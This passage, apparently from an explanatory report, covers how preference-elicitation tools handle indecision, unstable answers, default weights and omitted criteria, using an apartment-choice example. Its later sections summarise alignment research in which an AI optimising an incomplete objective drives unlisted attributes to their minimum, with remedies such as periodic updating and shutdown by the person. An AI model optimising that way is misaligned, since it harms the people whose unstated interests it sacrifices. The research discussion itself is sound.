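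Of the people who had to choose, 57% made choices that all fitted a single ranking, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers adjusted for that, the scores were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.61. The effect was clearer among people who described themselves in a questionnaire as indecisive. Of these, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose, against 78% when they could defer. For decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%.

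Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment most closely resembles an elicitation tool. They asked 639 people to compare gambles and told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers and later choose a gamble for them. Participants could prefer either gamble, rank the two "exactly the same", or say "I don't know". The algorithm ignored the "I don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give that answer when stating a preference or a tie would mislead it.

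About 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but that answer came up in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants also seemed to understand the difference between ranking two gambles the same and not knowing which they preferred. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were further apart. When the researchers told people the exact probabilities, 37% still said "I don't know" at least once, so uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause.

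The same people also made all the comparisons without the last two options. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they didn't have to state one, and about 95% of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that some of these reversals occur because people's preferences are incomplete without their knowing it. Ordinary mistakes could also produce reversals, although they were most common on the questions where other people said "I don't know".

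### Indecision and instability in moral choices

People may avoid a moral choice for reasons that would not apply to choosing headphones. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while 62 others could also flip a coin. The second group chose the coin about 30% of the time.

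McElfresh and colleagues' data contradict the assumption, made by many researchers, that people who opt for a coin flip see the two patients as equivalent and would split evenly if they had to choose. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each case received 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, dividing the coin flips evenly would give that patient only 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who would have flipped a coin leaned towards the more popular patient.

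A second study compared several explanations for indecision. People might flip a coin when the patients seem nearly equal, when both seem very deserving, when neither does, or when each has an advantage over the other. The researchers fitted a model of each explanation to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. No model was best overall. The near-equality model predicted best for 27% of participants and the "both deserving" model for 21%. The model based on conflicting advantages, which is the closest to incomparability, was best for no one. But that model assumed people choose readily only if one patient is better on every feature, so the result doesn't rule out milder kinds of conflict.

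Even people who do choose may choose differently the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people similar kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases were repeated, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 participants, people departed from their usual answer in at most 1% of responses to the three easy cases and 12 to 14% of responses to the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

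Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were less stable when a person's estimated scores for the two patients were close. Boerstler and colleagues note that indifference could also explain this, since someone who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney can choose differently each time without changing their mind. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often take changing answers as evidence against stable and complete preferences, but the changes alone don't show which explanation is right.

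Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and tested the models on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This comparison exaggerates how much people differ from themselves relative to others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had more data and less noise. Models of a simulated participant who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89% of pairs from one session to the next, so about half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person came from the modelling.

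### When the question creates the answer

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained unstable answers by arguing that people often have no ready-made preference to report and construct one when asked. The main evidence is a pattern called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. They focus more on the chance of winning when choosing and on the size of the prize when pricing.

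If a user has no settled preference between B and C, a tool that asks them to choose one and a tool that asks how much rent they would pay for each could record opposite preferences, without either tool making a calculation error.

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less when they had to pick one, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. One patient was better or equal on every feature, so this can't be incomparability in the usual sense. The participants probably thought that such a small difference should not decide who gets a kidney. A tool that offered only two answers would have recorded a strong preference against drinkers.

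Consistency doesn't prove that a preference existed before the interview, either. In the headset experiment, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu among people who had to choose, even though they received no new information. They may have been discovering what they wanted, or they may have started following a rule, such as always picking the better-known brand, and the tool's record would look the same in both cases.

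The lack of a settled preference matters more when a tool chooses its questions based on earlier answers, because an answer created by the first question will influence every later question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers using such methods for moral preferences need to check both their modelling assumptions and how much people's answers are likely to vary.

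In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if questions help to build preferences, interviewers need something like a building code. A good interview would make sure that people had considered the relevant facts and trade-offs before they answered. By this standard, an interview with fewer questions isn't necessarily better, because the user may answer before considering enough of them.

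### What a tool can do with "I can't decide"

The simplest improvement is to offer and store "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers. If the apartment hunter can't decide, the tool can ask whether they prefer B+ to C. Choosing B+ suggests that B and C were nearly tied. If they still can't decide, the tool can ask how far B's rent would have to fall before they preferred it, which would measure the size of the conflict.

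The tool can also explain that B has the shorter commute, while C is cheaper and quieter, and then ask whether more information would help. Someone who wants to know how loud the street is at night, for example, could visit then to find out.

Another option is to return to the question later. Costa-Gomes and colleagues expect this to produce additional reliable information if people have thought about the options in the meantime. But in their experiment, people deferred just as often late in the session as early in it, so returning after ten more questions may be too soon. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high, as in kidney allocation, but not for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit.

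There are also good reasons to make people choose. The apartment hunter has to live somewhere, and another tenant may take both apartments before the hunter decides. If people can easily decline to answer, they can avoid effort or responsibility, and each unanswered question gives the tool less information. The kidney votes suggest that people who would rather not choose often lean one way, and a tool that let them opt out would not detect this. Despite their findings, Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs, because incompleteness was so rare. They expect incompleteness to be more common with complicated options. In a version of their experiment with hidden payoffs and deliberately confusing gambles, 76% of people said "I don't know" at least once.

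A tool can get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking the user to choose and then to say how sure they are. Adam and Destercke's method could store an unsure answer with low confidence. This suits a user who leans towards B, but the answer still counts as evidence that they prefer B, so it would misrepresent someone who picked B only because they had to pick something.

The tool can act on that user's choice without treating it as a preference. Suppose they take B because the landlord needs an answer by Friday. If the tool also records "B over C", it will infer that the commute weight is at least 0.4. If B then falls through, the tool would rank a new apartment with scores of 3, 8 and 3 above one with scores of 5, 5 and 5, because that comparison involves the same trade-off. It would do this even though the user never said they preferred that trade-off and had mentioned only needing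 somewhere to live by Friday.

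## What goes wrong when a tool fills the gaps with its own assumptions?

A tool that records a forced choice as a preference adds a comparison the user never made. Tools also add comparisons in other ways, often because a later step needs a complete model. For instance, a program that sorts options by score needs a score for every option. These added comparisons can lead to bad recommendations even when the tool already has all the criteria the user cares about.

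### Picking one completion and hiding the rest

Suppose the tool gives rent, commute and quiet equal weights before asking the user anything. C then has a utility of 6, A and B have 5.67 each, and D has 3.67. The tool recommends C, and its output looks the same as it would after an hour-long interview with the user. The output doesn't show that C's lead comes from the designer's choice of weights, or that C could leave the user 3 points worse off than another option would.

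Recommending C is reasonable at this stage, because minimax regret also favours it, and so does expected utility if all weights are equally likely. The user's first answer, "C over A", is consistent with equal weights, so a tool that only checks its stored weights against the answers will keep them and go on recommending C. After that answer, however, both expected utility and minimax regret favour B.

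Fitting the weights to the user's answers doesn't remove the problem. UTA, the predecessor of UTA-GMS, finds one additive utility function that reproduces the user's ranking of a few familiar options, then uses it to rank everything else. Usually many functions fit. Greco and colleagues call the choice of one "arbitrary" unless the user makes it, and most users would find it hard to choose between utility curves. In the apartment example, the weights that fit "C over A" form a four-sided region, and the software for such problems often returns a corner. B is best at two corners and C at the other two, so the recommendation can depend on which corner the software returns.

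In *Toy model piece #1* (2019), Stuart Armstrong proposed an explicit rule for completing someone's preferences, though he later replaced it. If a person has ranked several options in a chain, the rule gives those options evenly spaced utilities centered on zero, so four options get −3, −1, 1 and 3. Options the person hasn't mentioned get 0.

A commenter showed that this rule is sensitive to how finely someone divides up the options. Suppose a user ranks four apartments in one district and three in another, but never compares the districts. The best apartment in the first district scores 3 and the best in the second scores 2. If the second district then gains two near-copies of its worst apartment, each slightly worse than the last, it has five apartments, so its best one scores 4 and moves into first place.

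Armstrong replied that such tiny differences belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. Another commenter objected that a chain of good options and a chain of terrible ones get the same average utility. Armstrong answered that a further preference would be needed to rank the good chain above the terrible one. Both replies rely on information that the original rankings don't contain, so someone still has to ask for it.

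### Storing missing comparisons as ties

Armstrong's rule for more complicated partial orders makes the steps between directly ranked options as equal as possible. After the user ranks C over A, the rule gives B and C the same utility, and A and D the same utility, even though the user hasn't compared either pair.

A cruder tool might store every missing comparison as a tie. If the user has only said "C over A", then A and B are unranked, and so are B and C. Storing both pairs as ties implies, by transitivity, that A is as good as C, which contradicts the user's answer. UTA turns each tie into an equation, so it would require U(A) = U(B) and U(B) = U(C), and no utility function could satisfy both equations and the user's answer. The tool might then ask the user to withdraw an accurate answer.

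UTA makes this mistake easy because it requires a complete ranking of the familiar options, so a user who can't compare two of them has to rank one higher or declare a tie. The later UTA-GMS method doesn't require a complete ranking.

A false tie does more harm when it causes no contradiction. Suppose the tool leaves A and B unranked but stores B and C as equally good. A tie is a much stronger claim than a preference, because "B over C" would mean that the commute weight is at least 0.4, while a tie means that it is exactly 0.4. B and C are then both worth 6 under all the remaining weights, so the tool reports a maximum regret of zero for each, when the correct figures are 2 for B and 3 for C.

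The false tie also affects how the tool ranks apartments that come on the market later. The tool would rate an apartment with scores of 5, 8 and 5 as certainly better than C, because that apartment is worth 6.2 when the commute weight is 0.4. But a user whose commute weight is below one third would prefer C.

### False certainty from the wrong form of model

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose the user instead judges each apartment by its worst score, because one serious drawback spoils the whole place. Of two new apartments, E scores 1 for rent, 9 for commute and 6 for quiet, and F scores 4, 6 and 5. This user prefers F because its worst score is 4, while E's is 1.

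The tool assumes that the user's preferences follow a weighted sum and asks about other apartments. The table shows the user's answers, all truthful, and the smallest lead E could have over F under the weights consistent with those answers.

| Answer | Worst scores | E's smallest possible lead over F |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | −3 |
| C (6, 6, 6) over A (9, 3, 5) | 6 and 3 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5) over (9, 4, 4) | 5 and 4 | 0.2 |
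| (5, 5, 5) over (10, 4, 5) | 5 and 4 | 1 |

After one answer, the tool treats E as certainly at least as good as F, and after three, as certainly better by at least a full point. The answers never contradict each other, so the tool detects no problem, even though each one moves its model further from the user's actual preferences. The user's first answer meant that a commute score of 3 was unacceptable, but the tool recorded it as a willingness to give up rent for commute and quiet at a fixed rate.

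Falling minimax regret is poor evidence that a tool is learning the user's preferences. Minimax regret can't rise as the user answers more questions, even if the user's true utility function isn't in the set the tool considers, so it can fall whether the tool's assumptions are right or wrong.

Adam and Destercke simulated users who answered at random 30% of the time. When the tool treated every answer as free of error, the regret it computed fell at each step, but the actual loss could rise. Random answers between two options are right half the time, so only about 15% of answers were wrong, but the average loss was still more than twice as high as when the tool gave each answer a confidence of 0.7. Adam and Destercke didn't report the loss for users who judged options mainly by their worst score.

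### Answers that have gone out of date

Suppose the apartment hunter said they preferred C to A while they were commuting to an office every day. They then take a job they can mostly do from home, and their weights change to 0.5 for rent, 0.1 for commute and 0.4 for quiet. A is now worth 6.8, C is worth 6 and B is worth 4.5. When the tool asks "B or C?", they truthfully say C. The tool combines this with the old answer, concludes that C is certainly best, and reports a maximum regret of zero, but the actual loss is 0.8. Because the two answers are consistent, nothing prompts the tool to ask about A again, even though the user would no longer give the first answer.

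Armstrong describes the general problem in an earlier post, *Partial preferences and models*. Anyone who states a preference assumes that background conditions will stay within a normal range. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home can ignore the position of the Voyager 2 space probe, unless it is about to land on them. People rarely state these conditions, and Armstrong notes that their sense of them is "implicit, incomplete, and often wrong". A tool that stores only "C over A" does not record these assumptions.

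*Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method* (Goodwin, 2019) discusses companies that evaluate strategies under several possible futures. Earlier work with an English insurer and an Italian property developer found that decision makers may want to weigh criteria differently in different futures, because their priorities depend on business conditions. Asking for separate weights for each future adds less work than one might expect. With four strategies, four criteria and four futures, it raises the number of judgements from 68 to 80.

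Weights can also become wrong when only the list of options changes. Many methods define a criterion's weight as the value of going from the worst available option to the best on that criterion. Suppose rent and commute scores both run from 3 to 9, and the apartment hunter says that going from worst to best matters equally on each. Someone else then rents apartment A, which leaves rent scores running from 3 to 6 and commute scores from 5 to 9. The weights for rent and commute should now be in the ratio 3 to 4. A tool that rescales the scores but keeps the weights equal will overvalue rent by a third relative to commute.

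A tool could store the date and circumstances of each answer and ask again after the user moves or starts a new job. It could also assign less confidence to older answers, as Adam and Destercke's method allows, but the designer would then have to assume how quickly preferences change.

### The case for defaults

A tool may still be right to fill in some weights it hasn't elicited. The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. It compared ways of making predictions in five studies, such as predicting students' grades from test scores and other measures. One method put all the measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights. In all five studies, it predicted the outcome better than human judges did on average. When the outcome was faculty ratings of psychology graduate students,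 the equal-weight predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's predictions. Four studies also tested regression weights on new data, and equal weights did better in three of them.

This works because weights close to the best ones produce almost the same results, a property called a "flat maximum". For example, if two measures are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second one double. Dawes says this robustness requires that the measures be on comparable scales and that the designer know whether more of each is good or bad. The measures also should not be negatively correlated.

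A tool can do better by asking the user to rank the criteria and then converting the ranking into weights. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas for this and found all of them "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best option. The most accurate used rank order centroid weights, which are the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. With *n* criteria, the weight of the criterion in position *i* is

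wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

For three criteria, the weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The tool recommends B if the apartment hunter ranks the commute first, A if they rank rent first, and C if they rank quiet first, regardless of how they order the other two criteria. If the ranking is right and utility is a weighted sum, the recommended apartment is never more than 1 point worse than the best one. With equal weights, C could be 3 points worse.

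More recent simulations show a similar advantage. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, measured how often each method picked the option that was best under the simulated user's true weights. The results for equal weights are given as ranges because the true weights were generated in different ways.

| Size of problem | Rank order centroid | Equal weights | Random pick |
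|---|---|---|---|
| 3 criteria, 3 options | 89% | 66–72% | 33% |
| 6 criteria, 6 options | 83% | 54–63% | 17% |
| 9 criteria, 9 options | 80% | 47–59% | 11% |

Supporters of such shortcuts also argue that easier questions get more reliable answers. Goodwin describes this as the case for "heroic approximation", where better answers more than make up for a cruder model. Goodwin tested an even simpler method that also replaces the options' scores with ranks. It performed well in 250,000 simulated decisions, and on large problems it did better than a method that used rank order centroid weights.

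Equal weights are a worse choice than asking the user, even when the user's answers contain mistakes. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated users who made random errors when judging the weights. Equal weights did substantially worse than weights based on rankings in every case. Asking how many times more important one criterion is than another worked better than ranking when errors were small or moderate, and as well as ranking when they were large.

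### When defaults work

Part of the success of rank order centroid weights comes from the way researchers test them. In *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, Sarabando and Dias (2009) drew each simulated user's weights at random, giving an equal chance to every set of weights that fitted the ranking. Rank order centroid weights are the average of those sets, so choosing by them maximises expected utility in such a test, and no other method that uses only the ranking can have a smaller average loss.

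*A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* reports that the ranking of the weighting formulas depends entirely on how the simulation generates the true weights. Rank order centroid weights perform best when simulated users divide a fixed number of points among the criteria. Goodwin notes that a different formula, in which weights fall by equal steps, does better when users rate each criterion separately.

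Real users' weights give a less favourable result. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people. Rank order centroid weights did relatively poorly, and a formula that gives less extreme weights came closest. But the comparison didn't measure the quality of the resulting decisions, and fairly inaccurate weights can still lead to a good choice because of the flat maximum.

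In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, the psychologist Gary McClelland (1978) described a more basic problem with the evidence for equal weights. Choosing requires finding the single best option, whereas predicting grades requires being roughly right across the whole range of students. Dominated options can't be best, and the remaining options involve trade-offs, so a high score on one criterion tends to go with a low score on another. The correlation between low rent and short commute is −0.63 across all four apartments and −0.99 without D, which is dominated. Dawes's condition about negative correlations therefore fails among the remaining options.

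McClelland calculated how much utility is lost by using the wrong weights when options are described by two criteria and the best available combinations lie along a quarter circle. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option has a utility of 0.79. Using equal weights leads to an option worth 0.71, a loss of 10%, and reversing the weights leads to a loss of 40%. The loss from equal weights is never more than about 8% when the trade-off is so gentle that some option is nearly the best on both criteria, but it can be almost half when the trade-off is severe.

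Getting the order of the weights right removes most of the loss. In the quarter-circle example, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 for the smaller weight keeps at least 95% of the possible utility. McClelland also cites a car-rating system with 11 criteria and 24 cars. Equal weights led to a car that scored 59 under the system's own weights, compared with 68 for the best car. Weights based only on the ranking of the criteria led to the best car.

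In the 1970s, two researchers advised Denver on new ammunition for its police. Officials couldn't agree on how to weigh a bullet's ability to stop an attacker against the injuries it would cause, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally, and the city adopted the resulting bullet. Dawes counts this as a success, and the new bullet was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them. But McClelland calculated that someone who gave 70% of the weight to stopping power would get only 65% of the available utility from it. Switching from the old bullet was an improvement under any weights, but the best replacement depended on them.

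For a tool that advises one person, this evidence supports asking the user to rank the criteria before using default weights. Equal weights are easier to justify when trade-offs are mild or when the alternative is unaided judgement.

### Checking the assumptions

The simplest check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to find out whether the recommendation changes. McClelland's version lists the options that aren't dominated, chooses several plausible sets of true weights, and calculates how much of the possible utility the user would get if the tool had assumed other weights. For the three types of apartment hunter described earlier, the results are:

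| Weights the tool assumes | Recommendation | Rent type | Commute type | Quiet type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | C | 94% | 86% | 100% |
| Rent type | A | 100% | 66% | 90% |
| Commute type | B | 86% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages that make C look like a safe choice depend on where the scale starts. The commute type gets 6 of a possible 7 points from C, or 86%. But that user would get 4.2 points even from D, the worst apartment. Measured from there, C provides only 1.8 of a possible 2.8 points, or 64%. Reporting the loss itself is safer, because it is 1 point either way.

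A tool can also tell the user which assumption decided the result. After "C over A", a tool that still uses equal weights could explain that it recommends C because it assumes the commute has less than 40% of the weight, and that B would be better if the commute had more. Unlike a table of percentages, this gives the user a specific assumption to correct. The tool could then ask "B or C?", which avoids percentages. A tool can give such explanations only if it has an explicit rule to report, and a language model may be ordering options by a rule that nobody wrote down.

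Sensitivity analysis that only changes the weights can't detect that the model has the wrong form. In the example of the user who judges apartments by their worst score, E is better than F under every set of weights that remains after the three answers, so the result would appear completely robust.

To test the form of its model, the tool has to ask a question that the model already answers, such as "E or F?". A tool that chooses questions by value of information will never do this, because its model gives the answer no value. The designer therefore has to reserve a few questions for checking. The most useful are those to which two plausible models give different answers, as a weighted sum and a worst-score rule do for E and F. If both models recommend the same option, the difference between them doesn't matter for that decision. For example, before the tool asks any questions, a weighted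 sum with equal weights and the worst-score rule both rank C first among the original four apartments.

If the user answers "F", the tool can repeat the question later to check whether the answer was a slip. If they say "F" again, the tool should suspect that an earlier answer or the model is wrong. One repair Greco and colleagues suggest for UTA is to allow a more flexible curve for each criterion. That would help here, because a rent score of 1 could then be disastrous without making rent more important at higher scores. But it wouldn't help if the criteria interact, for example if quiet matters to the user only when the commute is short enough for them to be home in the evening. The tool would then need a model that doesn't simply add up a separate amount for each criterion. The user might also prefer F for something the model leaves out.

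## What goes wrong when something the user cares about was never asked?

A model can also leave out one of the user's criteria. This is worse than an unknown weight, because a tool can calculate the possible loss for every value that weight might have. It can't do that for a criterion missing from its model, so it underestimates its uncertainty.

Suppose apartment B is damp. The listings don't mention damp, and nobody has asked the user about it. The table adds a score for dryness. The user's true weights are 0.2 for rent, 0.4 for commute, 0.1 for quiet and 0.3 for dryness.

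| Apartment | Low rent | Short commute | Quiet | Dryness | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5.1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.6 |

Judging from the listings, the user says they prefer C to A and B to C. Both answers are truthful, because the three listed criteria contribute 4.8 points to B's utility, 4.2 to C's and 3.5 to A's. The tool recommends B and reports a maximum regret of zero. But B is the worst of the four apartments for this user, 1.2 points below C. It is worse even than D, which it dominates on the listed criteria. Dominance is normally the safest conclusion a tool can draw, but it covers only the criteria in the model.

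If the tool had the dryness scores but not their weight, the same two answers would leave B with a maximum regret of 8 points, because someone who cared only about damp would much rather have D. C would have the smallest maximum regret, 3 points, so the tool would recommend C, which is the best apartment for this user. It would also have a reason to ask about damp, whereas without the dryness scores it has no reason to ask anything more.

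A missing criterion can also distort the weights the tool learns for the other criteria. Suppose the user visits the apartments before answering, smells the damp in B, and says they prefer C to B. The tool infers that the commute has at most 40% of the weight on the three listed criteria, when its true share is 57%. Then the apartment above B comes on the market, with the same rent, commute and noise as B but a dryness score of 7. Because the tool doesn't include dryness, it scores the new apartment the same as B and ranks it below C, even though it is worth 6.9 to this user, more than any of the others.

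### Why optimising harder can make things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a machine that changes the world to suit an incomplete objective, instead of choosing from a fixed list. Their model works as follows:

- The world has *L* attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A function C, which also rises with each attribute, measures the resources a state of the world requires, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible.
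- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The person gives the machine an objective that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*.
- The machine moves the world through possible states, pushing this objective as high as it can go.

In their example, the designer of a content feed cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero. Compared with the best state, its score is higher (14.1 instead of 10), but the designer's utility is lower (14.1 instead of 20).

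Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could improve its score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included attribute, so the state would not be final.

The lowest value may still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is disastrous. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's utility down to *u* or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Here that means no attribute can rise or fall without limit inside the set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in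 any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) summarised the theorem as saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this takes:

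sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The condition holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as its attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and if each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

This also explains why a better optimiser can do more harm. At first, the machine may help the person by moving resources from an omitted attribute that is plentiful to an included one that is scarce. As it continues, each gain helps less and each loss hurts more. In the content-feed simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the objective included. A weak optimiser might have stopped before utility fell.

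### Does this apply to ordinary recommendations?

The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) raised a concern about how relevant the results are to current real-world settings. The results apply only partly to a tool that recommends apartments, because the tool can't make an apartment damper and the user can't lose more than the difference between the best and worst apartments on the list. If dampness is unrelated to the listed scores, the top choice from 500 apartments will on average be no damper than the top choice from five.

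But the two are probably related. A damp apartment usually has to be cheap or well located to attract tenants, so damp apartments will be more common among those with unusually good scores for rent and commute. A longer list can then lead the tool to recommend a damper apartment. Landlords who find out that the tool ranks apartments by rent, commute and quiet can also skip repairs and use the savings to lower the rent. The market would then behave more like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine, taking resources from the omitted attribute to improve the included ones. The damage would still have a limit, since at some point nobody would rent the apartment, so the first theorem is a better guide here than the second.

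### Limiting changes and updating the objective

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The objective then measures the person's utility with those attributes fixed, so any improvement in the machine's score is also an improvement for the person. This is difficult because the machine has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

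The other remedy is to let the person replace the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers omitted attributes only as needed to raise included ones. If the objective contains the *J* attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the machine's score also improve the person's utility. The person must update the objective before the world changes too much, so the machine must work slowly enough for them to keep up.

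Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the objective includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine holds the rest constant. If utility and the resource limit are suitably smooth and curved, this process leads to the best possible state.

Both forms of updating require the person to know which attributes matter most at each point. Someone who hasn't thought of damp can't add it to the objective. Updating is still the more practical remedy for an apartment tool, because the tool can recommend B, let the user visit it, and ask what they thought before they sign a lease.

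### Stated preferences as evidence about familiar situations

Suppose the apartment hunter chose their weights while looking only at new buildings, all of which were dry. Any weight on dryness would have led to the same choices, so leaving it out did no harm. When older buildings are listed, a tool that takes the stated weights literally will treat damp as irrelevant. A more careful tool would infer only that the weights worked well for new buildings.

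Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method for robots. A robot's reward function is a rule that scores what it does, much as a utility function scores options. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment).

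The number β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over true rewards from the stated reward. If two possible true rewards would have led to the same behaviour in the original environment, the robot can't use the stated reward to tell them apart.

In the experiments, a designer wrote a reward function for a robot crossing grass and dirt to reach a target. The test maps also contained lava, which covered 5% of the squares. A robot that followed the stated reward literally could drive through the lava, while one using inverse reward design could infer that the designer might have wanted any weight on lava, including a very negative one.

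The robot also had to plan cautiously, because maximising expected reward would have ignored how much the possible reward functions disagree. It chose routes by the least favourable of a sample of plausible reward functions, and it entered lava less often than the literal robot did. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only grass, dirt and targets. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference, because it had to use the 50 numbers to find a reward that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's output, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

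Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method works only if the robot's set of possible reward functions includes a reasonable approximation of the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the robot begins with a probability distribution over true rewards. An apartment tool would need some information related to damp, such as the building's age or photos of the walls, before it could consider that the user might care about damp.

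A tool can also apply this idea by collecting preferences separately for several situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a reward function for each environment and treats each function as evidence about a single true reward. The paper reports that this is easier for designers and leads to better performance. An apartment hunter could similarly set their weights once for new buildings and once for old ones, and thinking about old buildings might remind them of damp.

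### Asking about side effects before acting

An assistant that acts for the user can change things the user never thought to mention. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that has to reach a switch and turn it off. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes would require moving boxes or opening a door. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it hasn't been told about. It leaves the unknown features alone until the user gives permission.

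Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best plan would change it under some combination of permissions. In the example, one box and one door are irrelevant because no best plan would involve them. If the robot can ask about only *k* features, it chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret compared with any other set of *k*. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the algorithm found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when many features were relevant but the robot could ask about only a few.

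That algorithm requires the robot to have one safe plan already and searches for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has none. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Suppose one plan needs permission for X and Y, and another needs it for X and Z. The user has a 50% chance of allowing X and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others. Starting with the permission the user is most likely to give takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with X takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, methods based on this principle asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing each question with that strategy took about 41 seconds in the largest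 problems.

The safety guarantee in both papers covers only features that the robot's model represents. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has given the robot a set of features that the user also understands. If the model leaves out the carpet, the robot will walk across it without asking. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses side effects of this kind, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box over it. Its two remedies are to learn from the user's feedback and to change the surroundings so that the problem doesn't arise.

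### Asking about neglected criteria

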